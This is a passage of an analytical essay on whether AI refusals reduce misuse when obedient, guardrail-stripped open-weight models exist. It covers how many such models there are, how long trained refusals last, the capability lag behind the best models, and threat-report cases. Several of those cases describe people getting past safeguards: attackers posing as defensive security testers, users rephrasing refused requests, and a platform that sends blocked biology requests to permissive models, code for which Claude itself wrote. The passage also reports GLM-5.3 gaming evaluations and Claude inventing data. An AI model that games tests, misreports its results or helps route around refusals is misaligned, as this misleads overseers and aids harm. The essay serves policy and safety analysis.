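Small differences in method could hardly explain the tenfold rise between 2024 and May 2026. The later figures aren't directly comparable with those counts, because a tag count includes only models whose uploaders added the tag, while a search can also match a model's name. The July count also covered more labels than the others, so the difference between July and October is weak evidence of how fast the number grew.

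The totals also include many near-duplicates. Stokel-Walker found several modified versions of GLM-5.3 alone, some from the same uploader. Other models in the totals are probably too small to be very useful, since models that run on a cheap laptop are far less capable than the best. A misuser's best option would improve with one good copy of a capable model, but not with a thousand more weak ones.

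In other respects the counts are too low, because they leave out modified models that people keep private and models that carry other labels. Some developers may also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

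Obedient versions exist of several of the most capable open-weight models, which matters more than the total number of copies. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By early October, someone had uploaded a modified version to Hugging Face and advertised it for offensive cyber work, and Hugging Face had taken it down. Another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found modified versions of Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Nobody could check that for every obscure model, but it appears close to true for the well-known ones.

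A copy that remains online can also spread quickly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. These downloads were of the version with its refusals intact, but everyone who downloaded it had what they needed to make an obedient version.

### Obedient models on other people's computers

A misuser who lacks the hardware to run the largest open-weight models has to either pay for a service that runs them or find a server that its owner has left open.

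Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying publicly reachable servers that run open-weight models through Ollama, a program that lets people run such models themselves. A Reuters report from January 2026, carried by Newsmax, describes thousands of these servers, many of them running variants of Meta's Llama or Google DeepMind's Gemma. The researchers found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the model's guardrails.

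For about a quarter of the models, the researchers could also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts, belonging to about 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harmful activity. The proportion among the other three quarters is unknown, and a prompt that could enable harm doesn't prove that anyone used it to cause harm.

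The researchers warned that criminals could take over many of these servers and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. The owner would pay for the electricity and hardware, and an investigation might lead to the owner first. About 30% of the servers were in China and 20% in the United States, so no single government could shut them all down.

The survey covered only open servers, so it left out private machines that can't be reached from the internet and companies that sell access to obedient models. Unsecured servers may suit only some misusers. Most of them probably run fairly small models, which are more useful to a fraudster who needs thousands of plausible emails than to an attacker who needs a new exploit.

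### How long trained refusals last

Each of these sources would shrink if developers could make refusals that survive modification, but Casper and colleagues doubt they can. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them too burdensome for most people.

Removing a model's guardrails is not very difficult at present. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Such a laptop can't handle the largest models, but a group with better hardware can modify those too. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model still performed most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China,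 open AI debate back in focus*.

One reason for the low cost of removing refusals is that they may depend on very little of the model. Stokel-Walker describes 2024 research in which Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request. If refusing is that separate from the model's other behavior, someone can disable it without damaging much else.

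This suggests that how a developer teaches refusals might affect how long they last. A developer can train a model to decline certain recognisable requests, or try to give it broader values that lead it to refuse, such as concern for the people an attack would hurt. Refusals based on broader values might be harder to remove because they would draw on more of what the model has learned, and removing them might require changing the model so much that it became less useful.

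There are also reasons to expect no difference. Training gave the model its values, and further training can presumably change them. A misuser would only need to break the connection between those values and refusing, and that connection could be as easy to isolate as a narrow habit.

Casper and colleagues report that leaving whole fields of science or engineering out of the training data can make a model's safeguards more durable, but that filtering the data to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Missing knowledge therefore seems harder to restore than a tendency is to change, which counts against relying on values of any kind. But this evidence is indirect, since filtering data is not the same as training a model on broad values, and the question remains open.

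A direct test would compare two versions of the same model that refuse equally often, one trained on narrow refusals and the other on broader values. Researchers would measure how much work it took to remove the refusals from each version and how much ability each lost. The refusal rates would have to be equal at the start because a high rate on release doesn't guarantee durability, as GLM-5.3 shows. Claude would make an interesting comparison, but outsiders can't run the test on it because they don't have its weights.

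If broader values did last longer, that would mainly help developers who publish their weights and want their models to keep refusing. Misusers would find fewer good modified copies of those models, but they could still use models whose developers trained few refusals to begin with.

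## Adequacy: how far obedient models trail the best ones

An obedient model can replace a refusing one only if it can do what the misuser needs. In the earlier formula, this premise means that hB, the expected harm with the obedient model, is close to hA, the expected harm with the refusing one. How close they are depends on how far obedient models trail the best models and how much the missing capability matters for the harm in question.

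For some harms, the lag hardly matters. A fake nude photograph made with last year's image generator humiliates its victim about as much as one made with this year's, so hA and hB are nearly equal. Other harms grow steadily with capability. A better hacking assistant finds more flaws and gets further into a network, so a misuser who has to switch to an obedient model loses more the longer the lag. A few harms may need an ability that only the newest models have. Until an obedient model acquires that ability, hB is only slightly higher than h0, the expected harm with no model, so a refusal prevents nearly all the harm AI would have added, though it prevents very little afterwards.

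### Estimates of the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

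"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Their group's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

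The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models only on computer attacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the network attack, it only got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

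DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at such attacks even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on that kind of task was longer than the headline range. The gap on cyber tasks still appears to have narrowed, since AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

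Two newer estimates cover the models that followed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber tasks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted back from the day each open-weight model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score.

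| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, daily average, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General index, when weights came out | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
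| Raschka | General index, when weights came out | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index, when weights came out | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

Raschka's figures look shorter partly because he measured on release days, when the lag is at its lowest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. A misuser may look for a model on any day, so an average over all days, like Epoch's, better describes the lag they face.

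The lag might also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months and suggests it could grow to nine. It points to tighter American controls on advanced chips and new obstacles for companies that train their models on a competitor's answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release gives no sign of such growth yet.

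A short lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. On a recent version of Artificial Analysis's main index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, although Raschka put the same Kimi model only about three months behind on a different index from the same company. If the best models improve quickly, a model a few months behind can be much less useful for a difficult attack. The weakest-link argument depends on that difference in usefulness, while the number of months matters mainly to people preparing defences.

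### Why benchmarks can misstate the danger

Some errors make open-weight models look closer to the best than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. GLM-5.3 may also have gotten some of its scores unfairly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular found the model succeeded at multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. Finding a shortcut to a test's answer doesn't show that a model could break into a real system, which has no such answer to find.

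Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A misuser with the weights can also train the model further for one purpose, and no general benchmark would measure the effect.

Epoch also warns that its index leaves out unreleased closed models, so the true gap between open and closed models may be wider. That matters for defenders with early access to such a model, but much less for a misuser, who can't use an unreleased model whether or not it refuses.

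The lag also varies by skill. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CBS News reports that Moonshot concedes Kimi K3 trails the top models overall but claims it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A general score averages over such differences, but someone misusing a model needs only the skills that the planned harm involves. None of these benchmarks tests fraud or weapon-making.

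These lags are also for open-weight models as released, many of which refuse some requests. Someone has to modify the weights to make an obedient version, which may lose some ability. For well-known models, this step seems to add weeks at most, and the version of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic modified kept most of its abilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can make an open-weight model as dangerous as possible and then measure the result, rather than test the model as released. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test of gpt-oss, done before the model's release in August 2025. To estimate the most harm that someone with the weights might get out of the model, the researchers trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. In biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological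 threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" capability level for biology and cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

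The method is still useful because it measures the version that a capable misuser would build. But OpenAI could only test the training it thought of and was willing to pay for. A group with better data or more time might have done better, so the study may have fallen short of the "worst case" it aimed to measure.

The finding is now old. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6, from April, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but open-weight models had at least caught up with o3, the closed model that OpenAI used as a reassuring comparison. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later. The study therefore gives little reason to think that someone misusing a model in late 2026 would be limited to one less capable than o3.

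### Image abuse and fraud

Open-weight image generators were good enough for abuse years ago. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, found in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) that offenders could download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where nobody could detect them. These generators run on an ordinary gaming computer. The same tools can make a classmate in a photograph appear nude. The result only has to look real enough to humiliate or blackmail someone, so later models have made abuse faster and easier more than they have made each image more harmful.

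The adequacy premise is therefore nearly true for image abuse, because obedient image models work well enough for anyone who installs one. A refusing model can still stop a teenager who would never install an obedient one, but that is a matter of substitution, meaning whether people switch.

Simple fraud is similar. A convincing email to a bank's customers needs fluent language and some knowledge of how banks write, and models far behind the frontier have both. For a fraudster who sends a million of them, price may matter more than quality. AISI estimated that, on cyber tasks both models could solve every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These were not fraud tasks, but if the ratio is similar for fraud, a fraudster might well prefer the open-weight model even if Claude never refused.

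RedMonk, a technology research firm, makes a similar point about ordinary business use. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises its view that customers care more about whether a model is good enough for the job than about how capable it is. RedMonk takes the new Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard, and thinks open-weight models met it by April 2026, or July at the latest. After that lag of five to eight months, customers who needed nothing better had little reason to care about the remaining gap, and the same is true of fraudsters with modest needs.

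More ambitious frauds might still benefit from the best models. A system that keeps up a false romance for weeks, or impersonates a finance director on a live call, has to avoid mistakes over a long exchange. If the best models make fewer mistakes than obedient ones, a fraudster who has to use an obedient model can do less harm. There seems to be no good measurement of how much less.

### Cyberattacks

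Capability has a more visible effect in computer attacks. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The evaluators had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the comparison is suited to judging what those models' refusals withhold, but it is a poor guide to what the public versions would do for an attacker.

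K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. How much that difference matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. AISI puts the cost of a run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Even at that price, ten attempts would cost about $850, so a one-in-ten success rate would not much hinder an attacker who could fail unnoticed. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-guarded network, nine failures that set off alarms might end the campaign, and the more reliable model would be far more useful.

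The same evaluation shows why partial scores can mislead. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and it gives credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An attacker who needed that outcome would have found K3 useless for these flaws.

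GLM-5.3, released the following month, overcame that limitation. Anthropic's researchers reported that it built complete exploits on the same benchmark in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of this ability, succeeded in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Kumari adds that GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks on one of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, where neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on any.

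GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for the same model covers a broader set of cyber tasks. The two figures are compatible because a single ability can spread faster than the average across many.

Even an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview may trail the best models. The American models that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July succeeded on nearly half of the flaws, while GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview each succeeded in fewer than 15% of Anthropic's attempts. The two tests may have allowed different amounts of effort, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the best models had improved further by the time open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. If so, a frontier model that refuses could still withhold valuable help from an attacker with a hard target, but it would withhold almost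 nothing from an attacker whose target can be breached with an exploit written by GLM-5.3.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack requires knowledge, laboratory work, materials and time. Models have been able to provide much of the knowledge for a while. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Open-weight models trail the best models by several months, so they have probably passed the 2024 level too. It is much less certain what misusers could do with this knowledge.

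Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was how many completed the core sequence of tasks.

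Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist in 2025, since about 95% of participants failed with or without one. It fits an objection that @IT also reports, that the practical barriers to biological and nuclear weapons are far higher than those to attacking software.

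But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With nine successes in total, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The models could therefore have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The secondary results slightly favor AI. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and in cell culture 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled data that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

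The result also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might be held back by a few specific problems that a model could solve. Such people may be rarer than novices, but they are closer to succeeding and probably account for much of the risk.

The best open-weight models of spring 2026 scored about as high on general capability as the leading closed models of mid-2025. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5, released as the trial was ending, scores 150. The trial is therefore a reasonable, though indirect, guide to how much help a novice could have got from an obedient model in early 2026. It is a poor guide to the best closed models of late 2026, which are much more capable than anything the participants used and which no published laboratory trial has tested.

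If the newest models give novices real practical help and the obedient ones do not yet, refusals in biology are preventing a great deal of harm. If neither gives much help, refusals make little difference for now, because hA and hB are both close to h0. At least some people want the closed models' help. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. Those people evidently thought Claude was worth the risk of detection, though an open-weight model might have served them just as well.

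### The hardware and skill that large models need

The published lags refer to the best open-weight model, which most people can't run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). When compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, the weights alone fill 1,400 gigabytes. A typical data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 chips, and running it at a useful speed takes more. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, compressed the same way, needs about 60 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

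Renting the chips reduces the cost. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, as an illustration, 18 chips cost $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. A state or a criminal group that expects a large ransom could afford that. A person acting alone probably couldn't afford it for long, and would also need to spread the model across many machines and keep it working. Renting also creates a payment record and gives the cloud company a chance to notice suspicious activity.

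Most people who want K3 will therefore pay someone else to run it. By RedMonk's figures, K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5, but the company running it can monitor its customers. People who insist on privacy have to run a smaller model themselves, which lags the best models by more than four to seven months.

Smaller models are improving too. Anthropic's researchers gave the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at the developer's prices. The people who spent those 20 minutes were professional security researchers, who knew which flaws to choose and could tell whether the result worked. A beginner with the same model and budget might have failed. For a skilled attacker,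 the hardware needed for the largest models may be less of an obstacle than the lag suggests.

### What defenders can do with the lag

When the best models refuse and obedient models can't yet do the same things, potential victims have time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher, calls this time an adaptation buffer. She argues that once one developer has reached a new capability, the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly that keeping it from everyone else would require ever more intrusive controls. She thinks governments and companies should instead expect the capability to spread and use the buffer to make society more resilient.

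Suppose misusers with a new capability would carry out two attacks a month if nobody defended against them. If an obedient model has the capability from the start, there are 24 attacks in the first year. If all the leading models refuse and an obedient one catches up after five months, there are 14, so the delay prevents ten. Once the obedient model catches up, attacks continue at the same rate as if nobody had ever refused.

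Now suppose defenders begin work at once, and each month they remove another tenth of the original attack rate. With no lag there would be 11 attacks in the year, because misusers could strike while the defences were still weak, but a five-month lag would reduce that to 3. Neither refusal nor defence alone would prevent nearly as many attacks. The result depends on defenders working during the lag instead of waiting for the obedient model to arrive.

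Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a period. Fasano and colleagues report that its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities widely available. The figure comes from the company that ran the project. Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody has updated for years. A lag of four to seven months is probably too short for equipment like that.

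For biological threats, the lag is even shorter relative to the work of preparing defences. Companies that make synthetic DNA could improve their order screening within months, but new vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings would take years. For image abuse, there is little left to prepare for, because obedient models have been adequate for years and no defence comparable to a software patch protects people whose photographs are already online.

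Defenders also need capable models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that open-weight models help provide them. Hugging Face's trouble with closed models during the OpenAI break-in supports their argument. But an open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. A developer can give defenders a head start by releasing a restricted model to them first, but only the defenders it selects benefit, and they may not include a small water company or a software project run by volunteers.

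## Substitution: whether refused users turn to another model

The third premise of the weakest-link argument is that refused misusers switch to an obedient model. A capable obedient model makes no difference to those who never use it. The share who switch, d in the earlier formula, probably varies a great deal with who is asking and what they want. It is also hard to measure, because a developer usually can't see what people do after they leave its service.

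### Four responses to a refusal

A misuser whose request is refused can rephrase it, switch to another model, continue without a model or give up. Each of these choices enters the formula in a different place.

| Response | Harm the person then causes | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase, or return with a new account | As much as before, if it works | The share j |
| Change model | hB | The share d |
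| Go on without a model | Whatever they can manage alone | Part of the average h0 |
| Give up | None | Part of the average h0 |

Refused users often try rephrasing first, because it takes only a minute or two. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several users who did this. An operation selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of its documents as political defamation. Claude also refused to write a weekly report on potential unrest for a user linked to Chinese security services. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Neither user needed another model, so these cases show that safeguards were weak but not whether refused users switch models.

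A refusal may also block only part of an operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that posted ChatGPT-generated text and images on X in apparent support of the Chinese government. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the group still had the other material ChatGPT had produced.

Whether someone changes model depends on what they would gain and what the change would cost them. Let v be the value of success to this person, pB their chance of success with the other model and p0 their chance with no model. Switching is worthwhile if

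v × (pB − p0) > s

where s is the full cost of switching, including money, set-up time and the risk of getting cheated or caught. Suppose a fraudster expects $10,000 from a successful scheme, and the other model would raise the chance of success from 20% to 30%. Switching is then worth $1,000 on average, enough to justify a few evenings of setting up software. A teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate may not think the result is worth even one evening.

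Skill lowers s. Hugging Face's staff could run their own models when closed ones blocked them, which most people would find much harder. Price matters less to criminals who steal access. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let customers' software use Claude.

Trust can raise s. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Someone shopping for an uncensored model in the same markets cannot easily tell whether a seller is honest.

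A misuser who fears detection may prefer a model on a private machine even if no closed model ever refuses. That person isn't part of N, the number of people who would use the refusing model if it obeyed, so a refusal neither stops nor displaces them. But fear of monitoring gives someone already using a closed service another reason to leave after a refusal.

The inequality applies only to people who weigh costs and benefits. Someone acting on impulse may not look for an alternative, or the impulse may pass before they install one.

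It also suggests that the adequacy and substitution premises tend to hold or fail together. The closer the obedient model comes to the refusing one in usefulness, the more a refused person gains by switching to it, so d should rise with hB. The earlier case, in which the two models were equally useful but only 60% of refused people switched, is therefore plausible only if many refused people act on impulse or don't know the alternative exists.

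### What the threat reports record

OpenAI's case of a user associated with Chinese law enforcement is among the clearest examples of someone going ahead after a refusal. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user came back with a status report a few weeks after the refusal, and OpenAI thought the campaign had probably used Chinese models run locally. OpenAI's researchers traced hashtags from the report to posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese community for artists. The posts are good evidence that the campaign took place, but the use of Chinese models is OpenAI's inference.

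Many misusers already have a second model when the first one refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Anthropic's report describes a network of deceptive dating apps whose operators used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. People like these can switch with almost no effort for any task the second model can do.

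Google's threat intelligence group also reported in November 2025 that Russian state hackers had used malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini refused another user, who then presented the same kind of work as a harmless exercise and got help. Some state hackers therefore use open-weight models, while others find it easier to persuade a closed model to help.

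Users banned by one developer sometimes turn up on another developer's model. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement, and Anthropic followed the tip to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Axios also reports that OpenAI disrupted a group that Anthropic had flagged in a threat report. Neither example establishes that a ban caused the move, since the users may have been using both services all along.

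Other banned users can continue without a hosted model. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. Such a group loses the model's help with future work but keeps what the model has already made.

For many attackers, AI may add too little for the choice of model to matter much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. If AI mainly speeds up familiar methods, a refused attacker could go back to using them more slowly without it. But the models have become much more capable since that report.

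### GTG-1002: a state group that chose a closed model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who chose a closed model even though open-weight ones existed. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

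Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators overcame Claude's training against such work by claiming to be employees of security companies running defensive tests. In the formula, they belonged to j, the share who get past the refusal, at least until Anthropic detected them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and alerted victims and authorities.

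Anthropic doesn't explain why the group chose Claude. One likely reason is that open-weight models were then well behind on cyber tasks. Even Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A weaker model would probably have made more of these mistakes and used up the human time the group was trying to save. Convenience may also have been a reason, since the group built its system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which already handled long tasks well.

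The group risked being monitored although it presumably had enough money to run a model privately. This is evidence that it valued a good closed model more than the open-weight alternatives of the time, though not of how much more. If the difference was only convenience, a ban would have delayed the group by a few weeks at most.

The group could probably have moved its operation to another model. It relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools and connected them to Claude through an open protocol that other models can also use. Whether it did move is not public. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the group may have been running other models at the same time. The case therefore supports the claim that hA was greater than hB in autumn 2025 but leaves d unknown.

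The attacker who turned to DeepSeek made the opposite decision. The best open-weight models have also become much better at attacking networks since 2025, so a group like GTG-1002 would have less reason to put up with monitoring in late 2026.

### The biological cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The headline of Combs (2026), *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, is blunter than the report. Anthropic notes that the people involved were working scientists and doesn't assert that they meant harm, since research on a dangerous virus can help develop vaccines as well as weapons. Two of the cases show how users responded when a model blocked this kind of work.

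In one of them, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments, planned for a military research institute, would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to American models. Because these customers disliked refusals, the platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

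In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator regained access within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

For this platform's customers, d was probably close to 1 for blocked requests. One developer had set up the switch for dozens of researchers, who may not have known which model answered them. An intermediary can remove the set-up effort that might otherwise stop an unskilled person. But the fallback model belonged to another company, which could have blocked the requests too if it ran the model on its own service. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected laboratories, which gave them a chance to block such requests.

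In the other case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on Anthropic's more capable models block high-risk work of this kind, so every exchange was with one of two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given.

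The researcher ended up using a less capable model from the same company. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the filters prevented most of the harm its best models might have added, even though the researcher never stopped using Claude. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards and couldn't see whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model.

In the remaining three cases, Claude largely did what the users asked, including drafting a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, so these cases provide no evidence about whether refused users turn to another model. They do suggest strong demand for Claude, because the users went to some trouble to reach it from places where Anthropic doesn't offer service.

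### Users whom no developer can see

All of these cases come from people whom a developer caught. Companies ban far more people than they describe. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million accounts banned for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025. Anthropic separately studied cyber misuse by examining 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. A large sample of banned accounts can show how people misused Claude, but not which model they used next, if any.

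Suppose a developer refuses 100 misusers. Thirty rephrase their requests and stay, 30 switch to a model they run on their own machines, and 40 give up. The developer sees 30 people keep trying and 70 stop. Of those 70, 43% have switched, but the developer's records would look the same if all or none of them had.

Threat reports are therefore biased in two directions. They omit people who gave up, because they make poor case studies, and people who moved to a private model and stayed there. OpenAI found out that the Japanese campaign had continued only when the user came back for help with the paperwork. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel rather than typical.

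Nobody can observe well how people use models run locally. CBS News notes that Anthropic could disclose the biological cases partly because its models run on a system it oversees. Even the SentinelOne and Censys survey left out private machines.

The absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Apart from one case of copying the model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the operations it described. Misusers may have given up because of the stronger safeguards on those models, or used older versions of Claude or another company's model instead. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

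Companies could learn more by checking whether users banned from one service appear on another, as the Kenyan case shows. Researchers could also recruit volunteers, give them a harmless task that a popular chatbot wrongly refuses, and record how many find another model. This would measure how much effort people are willing to make, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals and have less to fear.

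### Displacement in other fields

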